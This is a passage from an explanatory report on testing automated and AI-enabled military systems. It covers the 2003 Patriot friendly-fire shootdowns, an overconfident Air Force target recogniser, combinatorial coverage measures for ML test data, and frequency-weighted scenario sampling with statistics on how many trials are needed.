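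### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the engineering psychologist who led the US Army's study of operator performance after the shootdowns, reports that the batteries stayed in automatic mode but crews put their launchers on standby. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it. With the launchers on standby, it could fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready.

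On 2 April the radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If the same interference caused both reports, the second added almost no evidence that the missile was real, though it may have looked like confirmation.

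The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order therefore worked as an order to fire. As the interceptor closed in, its seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. IFF could do little to prevent this launch, because a ghost track has no equipment to answer a query.

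Lewis (2018) gives a different account in *AI and Autonomy in War*. He writes that the computer mistook the aircraft itself for a ballistic missile and recommended firing, and that an operator approved although available information showed that the target was not a missile. The official summary quoted by NBC News, in which the command centre ordered a battery "to launch status", fits Hawley's sequence better, but it does not show what the director intended or what the operators could see. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers that judgement hindsight. Central Command eventually decided against any disciplinary action (Ricks 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

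### A system designed for a different sky

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where aircraft and missiles mix and are easier to confuse. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley took part in studies suggesting that its automatic rules coped badly with ambiguous situations involving aircraft. The first guidance to troops was not to use the automatic mode.

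Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to manage each step of an engagement, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in automatic mode after the war and kept using it.

In the same war, a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because its software lost precision after running for a long time without a restart. Ding recounts that specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

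The Defense Science Board judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks. But over 30 days in Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The United States and four partners had roughly 60 batteries in the theatre, so some radars stood close enough to interfere with one another. A test of one battery alone could not have produced a ghost track caused by this interference.

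Communications were also worse than planners tended to assume. The Defense Science Board found that air-defence units lacked the links and software to combine data from their different sensors. A battery was often connected only to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes that link was weak too.

### Why a rare mistake became a common one

Suppose the computer recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. (The error rate and the test in the table are invented, and the figures for Iraq are the Defense Science Board's.)

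| | Test full of missiles | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 90 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 10 | 41,000 |
| Friendly flights expected to be mistaken for missiles | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| Share of apparent missiles that are friendly | 0.001% | 31% |

The software is identical in both columns. In the test, an operator who accepts every label will almost certainly make no mistakes, so the testers will almost certainly see none. In Iraq, one error per 10,000 friendly flights would produce 4.1 false targets over 41,000 flights, or 31 per cent of the 13.1 apparent missiles. Testers could correct for the difference by weighting their results by how often each situation occurs, but they would first have to measure the error rate on friendly flights, and ten flights are far too few for that.

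The actual record was somewhat better than the invented one. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. Hawley counts them as two of 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three of 12, or 25 per cent, by including an incident in which an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. The battery did not fire, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of false targets.

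Two events are too few to establish a rate, and a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000. The number of flights is also a crude denominator, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. If all 60 batteries had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations and less than one wrong launch per million observations. The Defense Science Board also put the possible observations in the millions and warned that, with so many, even very improbable failures could kill friendly crews.

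The overall figure combines launches at two kinds of target. Nine of the ten launches at supposed ballistic missiles were at real ones, but the only launch at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. Although one case is weak evidence about the error rate, it supports the British board's complaint that the criteria were based on missiles worldwide rather than on Iraq's.

Flying more ordinary traffic past a battery would have been a poor way to find these faults. Testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that mistakes are rarer than one in 20,500. That is about one and a half times as many flights as the coalition flew in the war. But the mistakes did not occur at random. The Tornado met fixed criteria because it was descending on a particular path with silent IFF, and another aircraft doing the same would probably have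 met them too. A handful of flights under those conditions could have revealed the weakness.

### Why the crews accepted the labels

The British board and Hawley both report that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Psychologists call excessive reliance of this kind automation bias. The crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but the Ministry of Defence found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. An Army board criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" in place of judgement. When nearly every missile symbol in a drill stands for a missile, crews can sensibly accept the label, but they do not learn when to doubt it.

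The rarity of real attacks made the job harder. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". With nine incoming missiles spread over about 60 batteries, most crews had little or no experience of a real engagement. Hawley also reports that the Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews after 1991.

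The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. That helps only if operators catch the computer's mistakes rather than accept every label. If they caught nine in ten, the false targets in the example would fall from 4.1 to about 0.4. Before the war, the Army assumed that crews would compensate for known classification errors, but Hawley found that nobody had ever tested this.

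Having a person decide when to fire may not be enough. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, attributes about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, including cases where soldiers judged the target for themselves. Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching an automatic system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. He still supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who had to approve every step. Tests of operator control therefore have to include both quiet periods and heavy attacks, because a crew that checks every label carefully may do well when the sky is quiet but fail in a heavy attack.

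### Which causes better scenarios could have exposed

The investigators emphasised different causes. Central Command pointed to the Tornado's IFF. The Defense Science Board cited problems with IFF in general, poor links between units and an operating philosophy that did not suit the war. Hawley puts more weight on automation that designers added without working out what it left for the crew to do. Ding points to an earlier cause, a development process in which soldiers tried the system only when it was too late to change the basic design. These explanations are largely compatible, but a good set of scenarios could have revealed more about some of these causes than others.

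The classification criteria were the easiest to test. A trial could have flown a friendly jet with its IFF switched off along the normal approach to an air base, past a battery with no link to headquarters. If the crew had not been told what was coming, the same trial would also have tested training and firing doctrine. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board later asked for similar training, using confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

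Reproducing the ghost tracks in a test would have required several radars close together, or a simulation that modelled their interference correctly. Testers who had never seen the effect might well have left it out of a simulation, so a large exercise with real batteries would have been more likely to reveal it. The misunderstanding over "ready" would have been easier to find, since one rehearsal with the command centre and a battery in automatic mode could have shown that the order led straight to a launch. But commanders introduced the standby procedure between the two shootdowns, which were less than two weeks apart, so they had little time to rehearse it.

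Scenarios would have been less help with the Tornado's electrical fault. A scenario can include an aircraft whose IFF has failed, but running it would not reveal why the IFF failed or why the pilot saw no warning. Engineers can investigate both on the ground by cutting the power in different ways and watching the warning light. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended changing the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggered the warning, and checking each aircraft's IFF by radio after take-off.

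However, testers had found part of the problem before the Tornado was lost, so a lack of scenarios does not fully explain the loss. Hawley reports that Patriot misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests before the war. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that testers had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

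After the war, the Army added oversight to the launch decision and taught crews to question the computer's labels. In 2006 it also tested new software, along with a command post meant to give battalions a better view of the airspace. Hawley, who took part in the evaluation, writes that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had arrived poorly trained, and planners rewrote parts of the test to work around their weaknesses. This made the results hard to interpret, because a good score could come from the easier script and a bad one from either the software or the training. The request to release the software to troops mostly left out the problems with crew performance. Ten years later, Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events departed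 from the script.

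## Recognising targets from the air: measuring which conditions a test set covers

An experimental US Air Force target recogniser failed in 2021. Because it had learned from examples, the Air Force had no written rules to inspect, as investigators did when a Patriot computer misclassified a Tornado jet as a missile. Almost everything public about the 2021 failure comes from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) picked up that December.

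The recogniser did well on its first task, finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson put its accuracy on the second set at "maybe about 25 percent". He was more worried that the software was confident of being right 90 per cent of the time. He blamed the training data. Having a drone pass only doubtful sightings to its operator would give little protection with such a recogniser, because it would mark few sightings as doubtful.

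Simpson did not say how many images were used, define accuracy or give a score for the original data. The 90 per cent could be an average confidence score or the share of cases in which the software was confident. A 2026 retelling by Military Times said the recogniser scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's account. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the new angle may not explain the whole drop. Each of the three could change or stay the same, which gives eight combinations, and Simpson described two of them.

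Better-documented figures also show that accuracy depends heavily on conditions. According to Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, the military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time overall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. Before a mission, testers would like to know which of its conditions they have never tested. The Pentagon's 2024 manual suggests checking whether combinations of features found in the field also occur in the test data, and combinatorial coverage is one way to do this.

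### Counting combinations

Testers first choose the factors that might affect the result, such as light or camera angle, and divide each into a few values. With k factors of v values each, there are v<sup>k</sup> combinations of all the factors. Ten factors with four values each give 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to test in flight.

Combinatorial testing therefore looks at combinations of only t factors at a time. There are C(k, t) ways to choose t factors out of k, and each choice allows v<sup>t</sup> combinations of values, so the total is C(k, t) × v<sup>t</sup>.

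| Size of combination | Ways to choose the factors | Value combinations per choice | Total | Number in one flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs (t = 2) | 45 | 16 | 720 | 45 |
| Triples (t = 3) | 120 | 64 | 7,680 | 120 |
| All ten factors | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Each flight has a value for each of the ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs. Covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 flights, and covering all the triples takes at least 64. Real plans need more because flights repeat some of each other's combinations, but a few dozen flights are enough for the pairs. Testers call such a plan a covering array. As Lanus and Freeman (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, its size grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so an eleventh factor adds few flights.

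The method assumes that a combination of only a few conditions is enough to cause most failures. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is well supported for conventional software. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, cite evidence that interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all failures. The assumption is much less certain for learned components.

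Testers can also measure the coverage of tests they have already run. Suppose the patrol drone from the earlier sections has made four flights:

| Flight | Dusk | Vehicle behind a hedge | Shallow camera angle | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

The team has tried every condition at least once. The four factors form six pairs with four combinations each, which makes 24 combinations, and the flights cover 19 of them, or 79 per cent. One of the five missing combinations is a vehicle behind a hedge at dusk. The hedge and the shallow angle always occur together, so if the drone misses the vehicle on flights 2 and 4, nobody can tell whether the hedge or the angle was responsible. The pattern of yes and no comes from *Assured Autonomy*, a talk by Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US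 standards institute NIST, who uses it with abstract variables.

### Aircraft over California

A commander cares less about all possible combinations than about those in the next mission. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), from Virginia Tech and NIST, defined a measure for this. Testers list every pair of values that occurs in data from the intended environment, T, and cross out the pairs that also occur in the existing data, S. The share that remains is the set-difference coverage:

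|T \ S| ÷ |T|

If the mission data contain 500 pairs and the training data contain 440 of those, 60 are missing and the result is 60 ÷ 500 = 12 per cent. Despite the name, a higher value is worse. S can be the training data, to find pairs the model had no chance to learn, or the test data, to find pairs that have not been tested.

The researchers tried the measure on satellite images from two parts of California, using a model that had to decide whether each image contained an aircraft. They described the images by 12 features and divided the range of each feature into three equal parts, which gives 594 possible pairs. SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), a set of slides on the same case, presents it as a military problem in which a model trained in the south has a mission in the north. The coverage figures below come from Kuhn's talk and from slides by Lanus, Lee and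 Freeman (2024) that have the same title as Cody and colleagues' paper.

| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Share of all possible pairs present | 83% | 93% |
| Share of the region's pairs missing from the other region | 2% | 12% |
| Model trained here and used in the other region | Performance fell | No fall |

The model trained on the smaller data set transferred better. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues argue that set-difference coverage could have predicted this. The southern images lacked 12 per cent of the pairs found in the northern images, while the northern images lacked only 2 per cent of those found in the southern ones.

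It is a good illustration but weak evidence, because with only two regions, a random guess had an even chance of picking the worse direction. Lanus and Freeman describe a more persuasive later experiment, in which researchers retrained a model with a few images from the new environment. Images chosen to fill gaps in coverage raised the model's accuracy more than the same number chosen at random.

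Cody and colleagues, whose work the Army Research Laboratory sponsored, tried a longer series of changes. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and its region on a map of image shapes that a second network had learned.

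| Rotation | Accuracy | Pairs in the rotated digits that upright digits lack | Pairs in the upright digits that rotated digits lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with error, but the correlation is in the last column, which counts familiar pairs that have disappeared. Someone testing a drone would normally look at the column before it, which shows pairs the model has never seen. That figure is 7 per cent both where the network was right 95 per cent of the time and where it was right 20 per cent of the time, so at least in this experiment, it did not indicate how much accuracy was lost.

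The measure was more useful for picking out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49 per cent of images whose pairs were all covered in training, and 18 per cent of images with at least one new pair. A tester with little time could reasonably start with the images that have new pairs. But the network also often failed on fully covered images, and at 90 degrees it classified only 21 per cent of them correctly.

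### When the list of factors misses the cause

The rotated digits also show that a coverage measure can miss a change in conditions if testers choose the wrong factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the region on the shape map, the correlation between coverage and error vanished, because the remaining factors hardly change when a digit turns. The Air Force could have had the same problem if its engineers had recorded only terrain, weather and time of day. They might have found every pair covered even though the camera angle had changed from oblique to vertical.

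The best reply is to find the important factors by experiment. Lanus, Lee and Freeman did this with RarePlanes, a public collection of overhead images of aircraft. They built a test set containing every combination of interest. They then removed one combination at a time from the training data, trained a model from scratch each time, and compared its results on test images that contained the missing combination with its results on those that did not. They kept the training set size and model design the same throughout.

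Landscape type, hour of day and image resolution affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found). Season affected only recall. The evidence is much stronger for landscape and hour, whose p-values (which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a difference) were below 0.003, than for resolution and season's effect on recall, whose p-values were between 0.02 and 0.04. Because five factors were tested, a cautious statistician would want values below 0.01.

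The camera's greatest tilt from the vertical had no detectable effect. This may still be consistent with the Air Force's experience, because satellite images probably span a narrower range of angles than the jump from an oblique to an overhead view, and failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. A factor that matters to one recogniser over one range may well not matter to another recogniser over a different range. The experiment also needs a new model for every combination removed, and it can only examine factors that somebody recorded.

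Other researchers measure coverage inside the neural network, which avoids having to choose factors. DeepCT, a method described in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), tracks which combinations of neurons the tests have activated and generates new inputs to reach the others. This may require a lot of computation for large models. Kuhn also doubts how closely such coverage relates to accuracy. In 2019 Li and colleagues reported no correlation between neuron coverage and the number of misclassified natural inputs. Cody and colleagues claim to have refuted that criticism, but their experiment measured factors of the images, so it gives little support for neuron coverage.

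### When a combination has only one example

A pair of conditions counts as covered as soon as one image contains it. When two settings together trigger a fault in a conventional program, it will often fail every time they coincide, so one test is enough to find the fault. But a detector may succeed on one image of a pair and fail on the next. In the first section's invented example, the drone reported 40 per cent of partly hidden vehicles at dusk. A single test of that pair would pass four times in ten, while five independent tests would all pass only about once in a hundred. Testers can fix this fairly easily by requiring several varied images of each pair.

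The training data are harder to fix. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may learn nothing from a combination that appears only once, so they measured how often each combination appeared. In a pilot study with several older machine-learning methods, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict which would happen, and adding more data did not always help. These results are evidence against a rule that 50 or 100 examples of each combination will be enough.

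Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, measure how much further examples improve a model. Their main case also uses RarePlanes, which has 8,525 images of 25,205 aircraft, many of them white and hard to see against snow. They train a detector repeatedly on different numbers of snowy and snow-free images, fit a statistical surface to the resulting accuracies, and use it to choose the mix of images to collect next. This improved the models more than collecting at random. Each snowy image may improve the detector more than a snow-free one, but too many can make it worse on ordinary ground, so the method needs an estimate of how often snow occurs in use. It has so far handled only two categories, far fewer than the 720 pairs in the ten-factor example.

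A covered combination may also contain only easy examples. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses coverage as a first step, then adds noise or deliberately misleading changes to the images and keeps the new tests that lower the component's score. Sahu and Carlan tried this on two components, one for recognising stop signs and one for railway tracks, and both scored worse on the enlarged test sets, as intended. They also warn that a coverage tool may produce requests for absurd scenes, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so someone has to remove those that are too unlikely or too difficult to stage.

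### Passing every pair

If failures occur only when more than two conditions coincide, a test set with several examples of every pair will still miss some of them. In *M3-Test*, published in November, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how many such failures are missed. They tested AI models that answer typed questions about ordinary photographs. They damaged the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 × 20 = 400 combinations, few enough to run all of them on each of 1,500 questions with each of four models.

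For two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the researchers selected the questions that the model answered correctly under each of 40 kinds of damage alone. The models got between 26 and 29 per cent of those questions wrong under at least one combination. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question had a few garbled letters, but said "brown" with both. The models failed under 0.6 per cent of the individual tests of combinations, so an average score would have looked excellent. About 90 per cent of the failures recurred when the researchers reran them, so few were due to chance.

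They then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. A covering array treats the type and strength of each kind of damage as four factors, and 25 tests are enough to include every pair of values from different factors.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Share of vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Covering array, every pair included | 53–57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that had most often broken other models | About 80% |

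A test set with complete pair coverage therefore missed more than four in ten of the vulnerable questions. This is largely because a failure that needs a particular blur and a particular spelling error, each at a particular strength, depends on a combination of four values, and the array contains only 25 of the 400 such combinations. The plan based on past failures did best, but it required first running the other models through the whole library. An air force could do something similar in simulation and use its test flights for the combinations that made earlier detectors fail. The percentages would probably differ for aerial targets, because these tests used small models and photographs with typed questions.

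### Inferring what happens between tests

No test set covers every condition, so testers must infer how a system will behave in the ones they left out. For conventional equipment, they can often do this using physics, as with the unguided bomb described earlier. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. Because engineers know which factors govern flight, they can infer from test flights near the edges of the envelope that the aircraft is safe between those points.

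This reasoning requires closely spaced tests, but it also requires that the factors testers vary are the ones that determine the result. With a black-box model, nobody can be sure that they are. Porter and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained where the edge of the road usually comes with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car may learn to detect the rise and pass every test of staying on the road, then drive off a cliff because the ground there doesn't rise. Its behaviour does not change suddenly at the cliff, because it has used the same cue throughout, but the testers were wrong about which cue that was.

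A recogniser could make a similar mistake by learning to look for runways instead of aircraft, and then fail when snow hides the runway. Measuring coverage can help only if the tester already suspects that the recogniser relies on runways. The tester could then find that the test set has no empty runways or aircraft on grass, and add images of both.

Porter and colleagues want testers to obtain a model of how the system makes its decisions and to test that model as well as the system's performance. Designers can often supply such a model for software built from separate modules with readable rules. For a large neural network, testers have to infer the model from data, which is harder, and a manufacturer's secrecy can make it harder still. The proposal is sound where such a model exists, but obtaining one for the detectors that most need this testing is still partly a research problem.

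Testers can still check their assumptions by looking for places where their predictions fail, as the report recommends. Suppose the patrol drone finds 90 per cent of vehicles with its camera 30 degrees below the horizontal and 80 per cent at 60 degrees. The team writes down a prediction of about 85 per cent for 45 degrees, then flies the test. A result of either 50 or 99 per cent would show that the team did not understand the detector. Porter and colleagues argue that unexpectedly good performance damages confidence in untested conditions as much as unexpectedly bad performance does. A correct prediction supports the assumed pattern only for the factors the team varied.

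The Pentagon's operational test office funded Lanus and Freeman's paper, and its staff attended a workshop on the methods in September 2024, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*. Virginia Tech has built a tool called CODEX to calculate coverage. Lanus, Lee and Freeman imagine a unit that has a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. If coverage is good enough, the unit uses the model. Otherwise it can look for a model with better coverage, collect images to fill the gaps, or have a person watch more closely whenever the system operates in one of those gaps.

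Close human supervision depends on noticing when the system meets conditions the test set didn't cover. Sahu and Carlan propose a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs during use and restricts the component's output. For the Air Force's recogniser, a monitor that relied on the software's own confidence would have been nearly useless. One that read the camera angle from the aircraft's instruments could have raised an alarm, if someone had included camera angle in the list of factors.

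## Sampling scenarios by how often they occur: a 2026 proposal from rail

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, testers need to know how often each condition occurs, as well as which conditions the test set covers. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes adding these frequencies to a description of the operating domain and drawing test scenarios from it at random. Wiesbrock, who works for the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, published the method in September with an example from driverless trains, which must detect obstacles and signals along the track.

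Wiesbrock expects any learned component to make some mistakes, so he treats a single failed test as weak evidence against the system. A buyer can still demand a low failure rate, but that rate depends on the mix of situations in which the system operates.

### Two testers and one classifier

Wiesbrock imagines software that tells dogs from cats in photographs. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and the seller has promised a German customer 90 per cent overall. Two testers choose 1,000 photographs each. One takes 900 cats and 100 dogs, and the other takes 100 cats and 900 dogs:

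(900 × 95% + 100 × 85%) ÷ 1,000 = 94%

(100 × 95% + 900 × 85%) ÷ 1,000 = 86%

The first tester would accept the software and the second would reject it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a random set of 1,000 photographs would contain about 571 cats and 429 dogs. The software would score 90.7 per cent on that set. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the success rates for cats and dogs by each animal's real share.

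The patrol drone from the earlier sections can produce the same disagreement. Suppose one team tests it on an open training area in summer and another on farmland in autumn, with 1,000 vehicle sightings each. (The trial figures are invented, and the detection rates and the forecast come from the first section's example.)

| Condition | Share the drone reports | Summer trial | Autumn trial | Analysts' forecast | Enemy hides at dusk |
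|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, in the open | 98% | 900 | 300 | 800 | 200 |
| Daylight, partly hidden | 90% | 80 | 400 | 150 | 300 |
| Dusk, in the open | 85% | 20 | 200 | 48 | 200 |
| Dusk, partly hidden | 40% | 0 | 100 | 2 | 300 |
| Overall score | | 97% | 86% | 96% | 76% |

If the army requires 90 per cent, the drone passes in summer and fails in autumn. The autumn team can reweight its results to match the analysts' forecast, which gives a score of 96 per cent, or to match an enemy who hides at dusk, which gives 76 per cent. The summer team can estimate the score under the forecast almost as well, because the condition it never tested makes up only 0.2 per cent of sightings. If the enemy hides, that condition makes up 30 per cent of sightings, and the score could be between 64 and 94 per cent, depending on how the drone performs in it.

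Reweighting therefore requires tests in every condition that matters, and enough of them, because a large weight magnifies the effect of chance. If the autumn team had seen only ten half-hidden vehicles at dusk, its estimate of 76 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine points.

### From separate frequencies to a full model

A table can list four conditions, but a railway has far too many combinations of conditions to list. Wiesbrock begins with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur, their attributes and the relations between them. For the train, these things include the track, weather, signals, road crossings, stations, woods and cars. He divides each attribute into a few classes. Wind, for example, can be calm, weak, moderate or strong. Choosing one class for every attribute gives an abstract scenario.

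The classes should be narrow enough that the system is about equally likely to fail in any scenario within the same combination of classes. The drone's class "partly hidden" would be too broad if the detector worked well on vehicles that were 20 per cent hidden but badly on those that were 70 per cent hidden. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can achieve this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine-grained as possible.

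The modeller then looks up how often each class occurs regardless of the other attributes, which is called its marginal frequency. Each season makes up a quarter of the year, and a weather service can supply the frequency of rain. For wind, Wiesbrock uses a standard formula, the Weibull distribution, so the software can recalculate the frequencies if someone moves the boundary between moderate and strong wind.

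Marginal frequencies alone do not determine how often two things happen together. Suppose the weather is cold 30 per cent of the time and it snows 10 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warm weather 7 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.1). The modeller adds a rule that it never snows in warm weather, which leaves only one possible table:

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
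| Snow | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| No snow | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

One rule is enough here because a two-by-two table with fixed totals has only one free number. A table with m rows and n columns has (m − 1) × (n − 1) free numbers, so five temperature classes and four precipitation classes leave 12. The rule about snow fixes only a few of these, and the modeller has to supply the rest.

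Wiesbrock's solution is to have the modeller describe a dependency as a rough curve, such as temperature rising until about midday and then falling. An algorithm then finds the joint distribution closest to the curve among those that keep the marginal frequencies. Mathematicians know this as the transport problem, which Wiesbrock explains with bakeries and shops. Each bakery produces a fixed number of loaves, each shop sells a fixed number, and a planner looks for the deliveries with the lowest total transport cost. In the weather model, the algorithm distributes probability instead of bread and minimises the gap between the temperatures and the curve instead of the transport cost.

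Real weather follows such a curve only loosely, so the modeller can add noise. With the classes of two attributes numbered in order, the algorithm gives each pair of classes (i, j) an initial weight of exp(−β(i − j)²), then rescales the rows and columns until the marginal frequencies are correct again. A large β keeps the two attributes closely linked, and a β of zero makes them independent. Where measurements exist, the modeller can choose the β that reproduces the observed correlation.

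The software then links the attributes in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each attribute's probabilities depend on the attributes that influence it. For a small weather model, the probability of a complete scenario would be:

P(season) × P(time of day) × P(temperature | season, time of day) × P(precipitation | temperature)

The vertical bar means "given". To draw a scenario, the software works through the network in order. It might first draw a high-speed line, which makes long, nearly straight sections more likely. It might then draw between three and seven sections of track, each with a length, curvature and direction. It adds weather, signals, crossings and cars in the same way. Finally, it replaces each class with a number. For example, a "fast" speed of 50 to 150 km/h might become 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn the result into images.

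Wiesbrock's demonstration includes a train, two cars on crossing roads, a few signals, a station and a wood. The vehicles move at constant speed over each interval, and drivers do not slow down near the crossing, a simplification he calls coarse. An earlier research project used a basic version of the model to produce test scenes for a prototype object detector. Wiesbrock has not yet examined the new technique in depth on a specific AI system or compared it with conventional testing, and he lists both as the next step.

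The assumed dependencies matter most for rare combinations. In the analysts' forecast for the drone, 5 per cent of vehicles appear at dusk and 15.2 per cent are partly hidden, so anywhere from 0 to 50 vehicles per thousand could be both. Assuming independence gives 7.6 per thousand, whereas the analysts expect two. As that number rises from 0 to 50, the drone's overall score falls only from 96 to 94 per cent, but the number of partly hidden vehicles it misses at dusk rises from 0 to 30 per thousand sightings. Weather records can help a modeller link snow to temperature, but they contain no information about whether an enemy is more likely to hide vehicles behind hedges at dusk.

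### How many tests are enough

When scenarios are drawn at random, testers can use ordinary statistics to calculate how many they need. To measure a failure rate of about p to within d, Wiesbrock uses the approximation n ≥ (z ÷ d)² × p, where n is the number of scenarios and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If the drone misses about 4 per cent of vehicles and the army wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, it needs about 1,500 sightings.

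A dangerous failure, such as firing at a friendly vehicle, has to be much rarer than that, and testers will often see none at all. They can still calculate an upper limit. If the failure rate is p, a single trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers can exclude a failure rate of p or more at 95 per cent confidence once this probability is no more than 5 per cent:

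(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of trials needed is always close to 3 ÷ p, so making the failure-rate limit p ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95 per cent means a run of passes this long would happen at most 5 per cent of the time if the failure rate were above the limit. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the system is safe, which would also depend on what testers knew beforehand.

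The zero-failure rule needs the fewest trials, but it rejects many good systems. A drone that fails on average once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as a limit of one in 1,000 allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 2,995 trials in a row. Testers can allow some failures if they decide on the number in advance. By another of Wiesbrock's formulas, they need about 20,000 trials and can allow about 12 failures if they want to accept this drone about 80 per cent of the time and a drone at the limit no more than 5 per cent of the time. If engineers retrain the detector after a failure, they have a different model, and the count should normally start again.

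The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a team flies 100 times at each of 30 sites, for 3,000 runs in total, and every run at a given site has the same result. The team effectively has only 30 trials, which can rule out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent. Random draws from a domain model would help, because each run would have a new setting, but mistakes in a simulator could still affect every run.

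#### Limits for each condition

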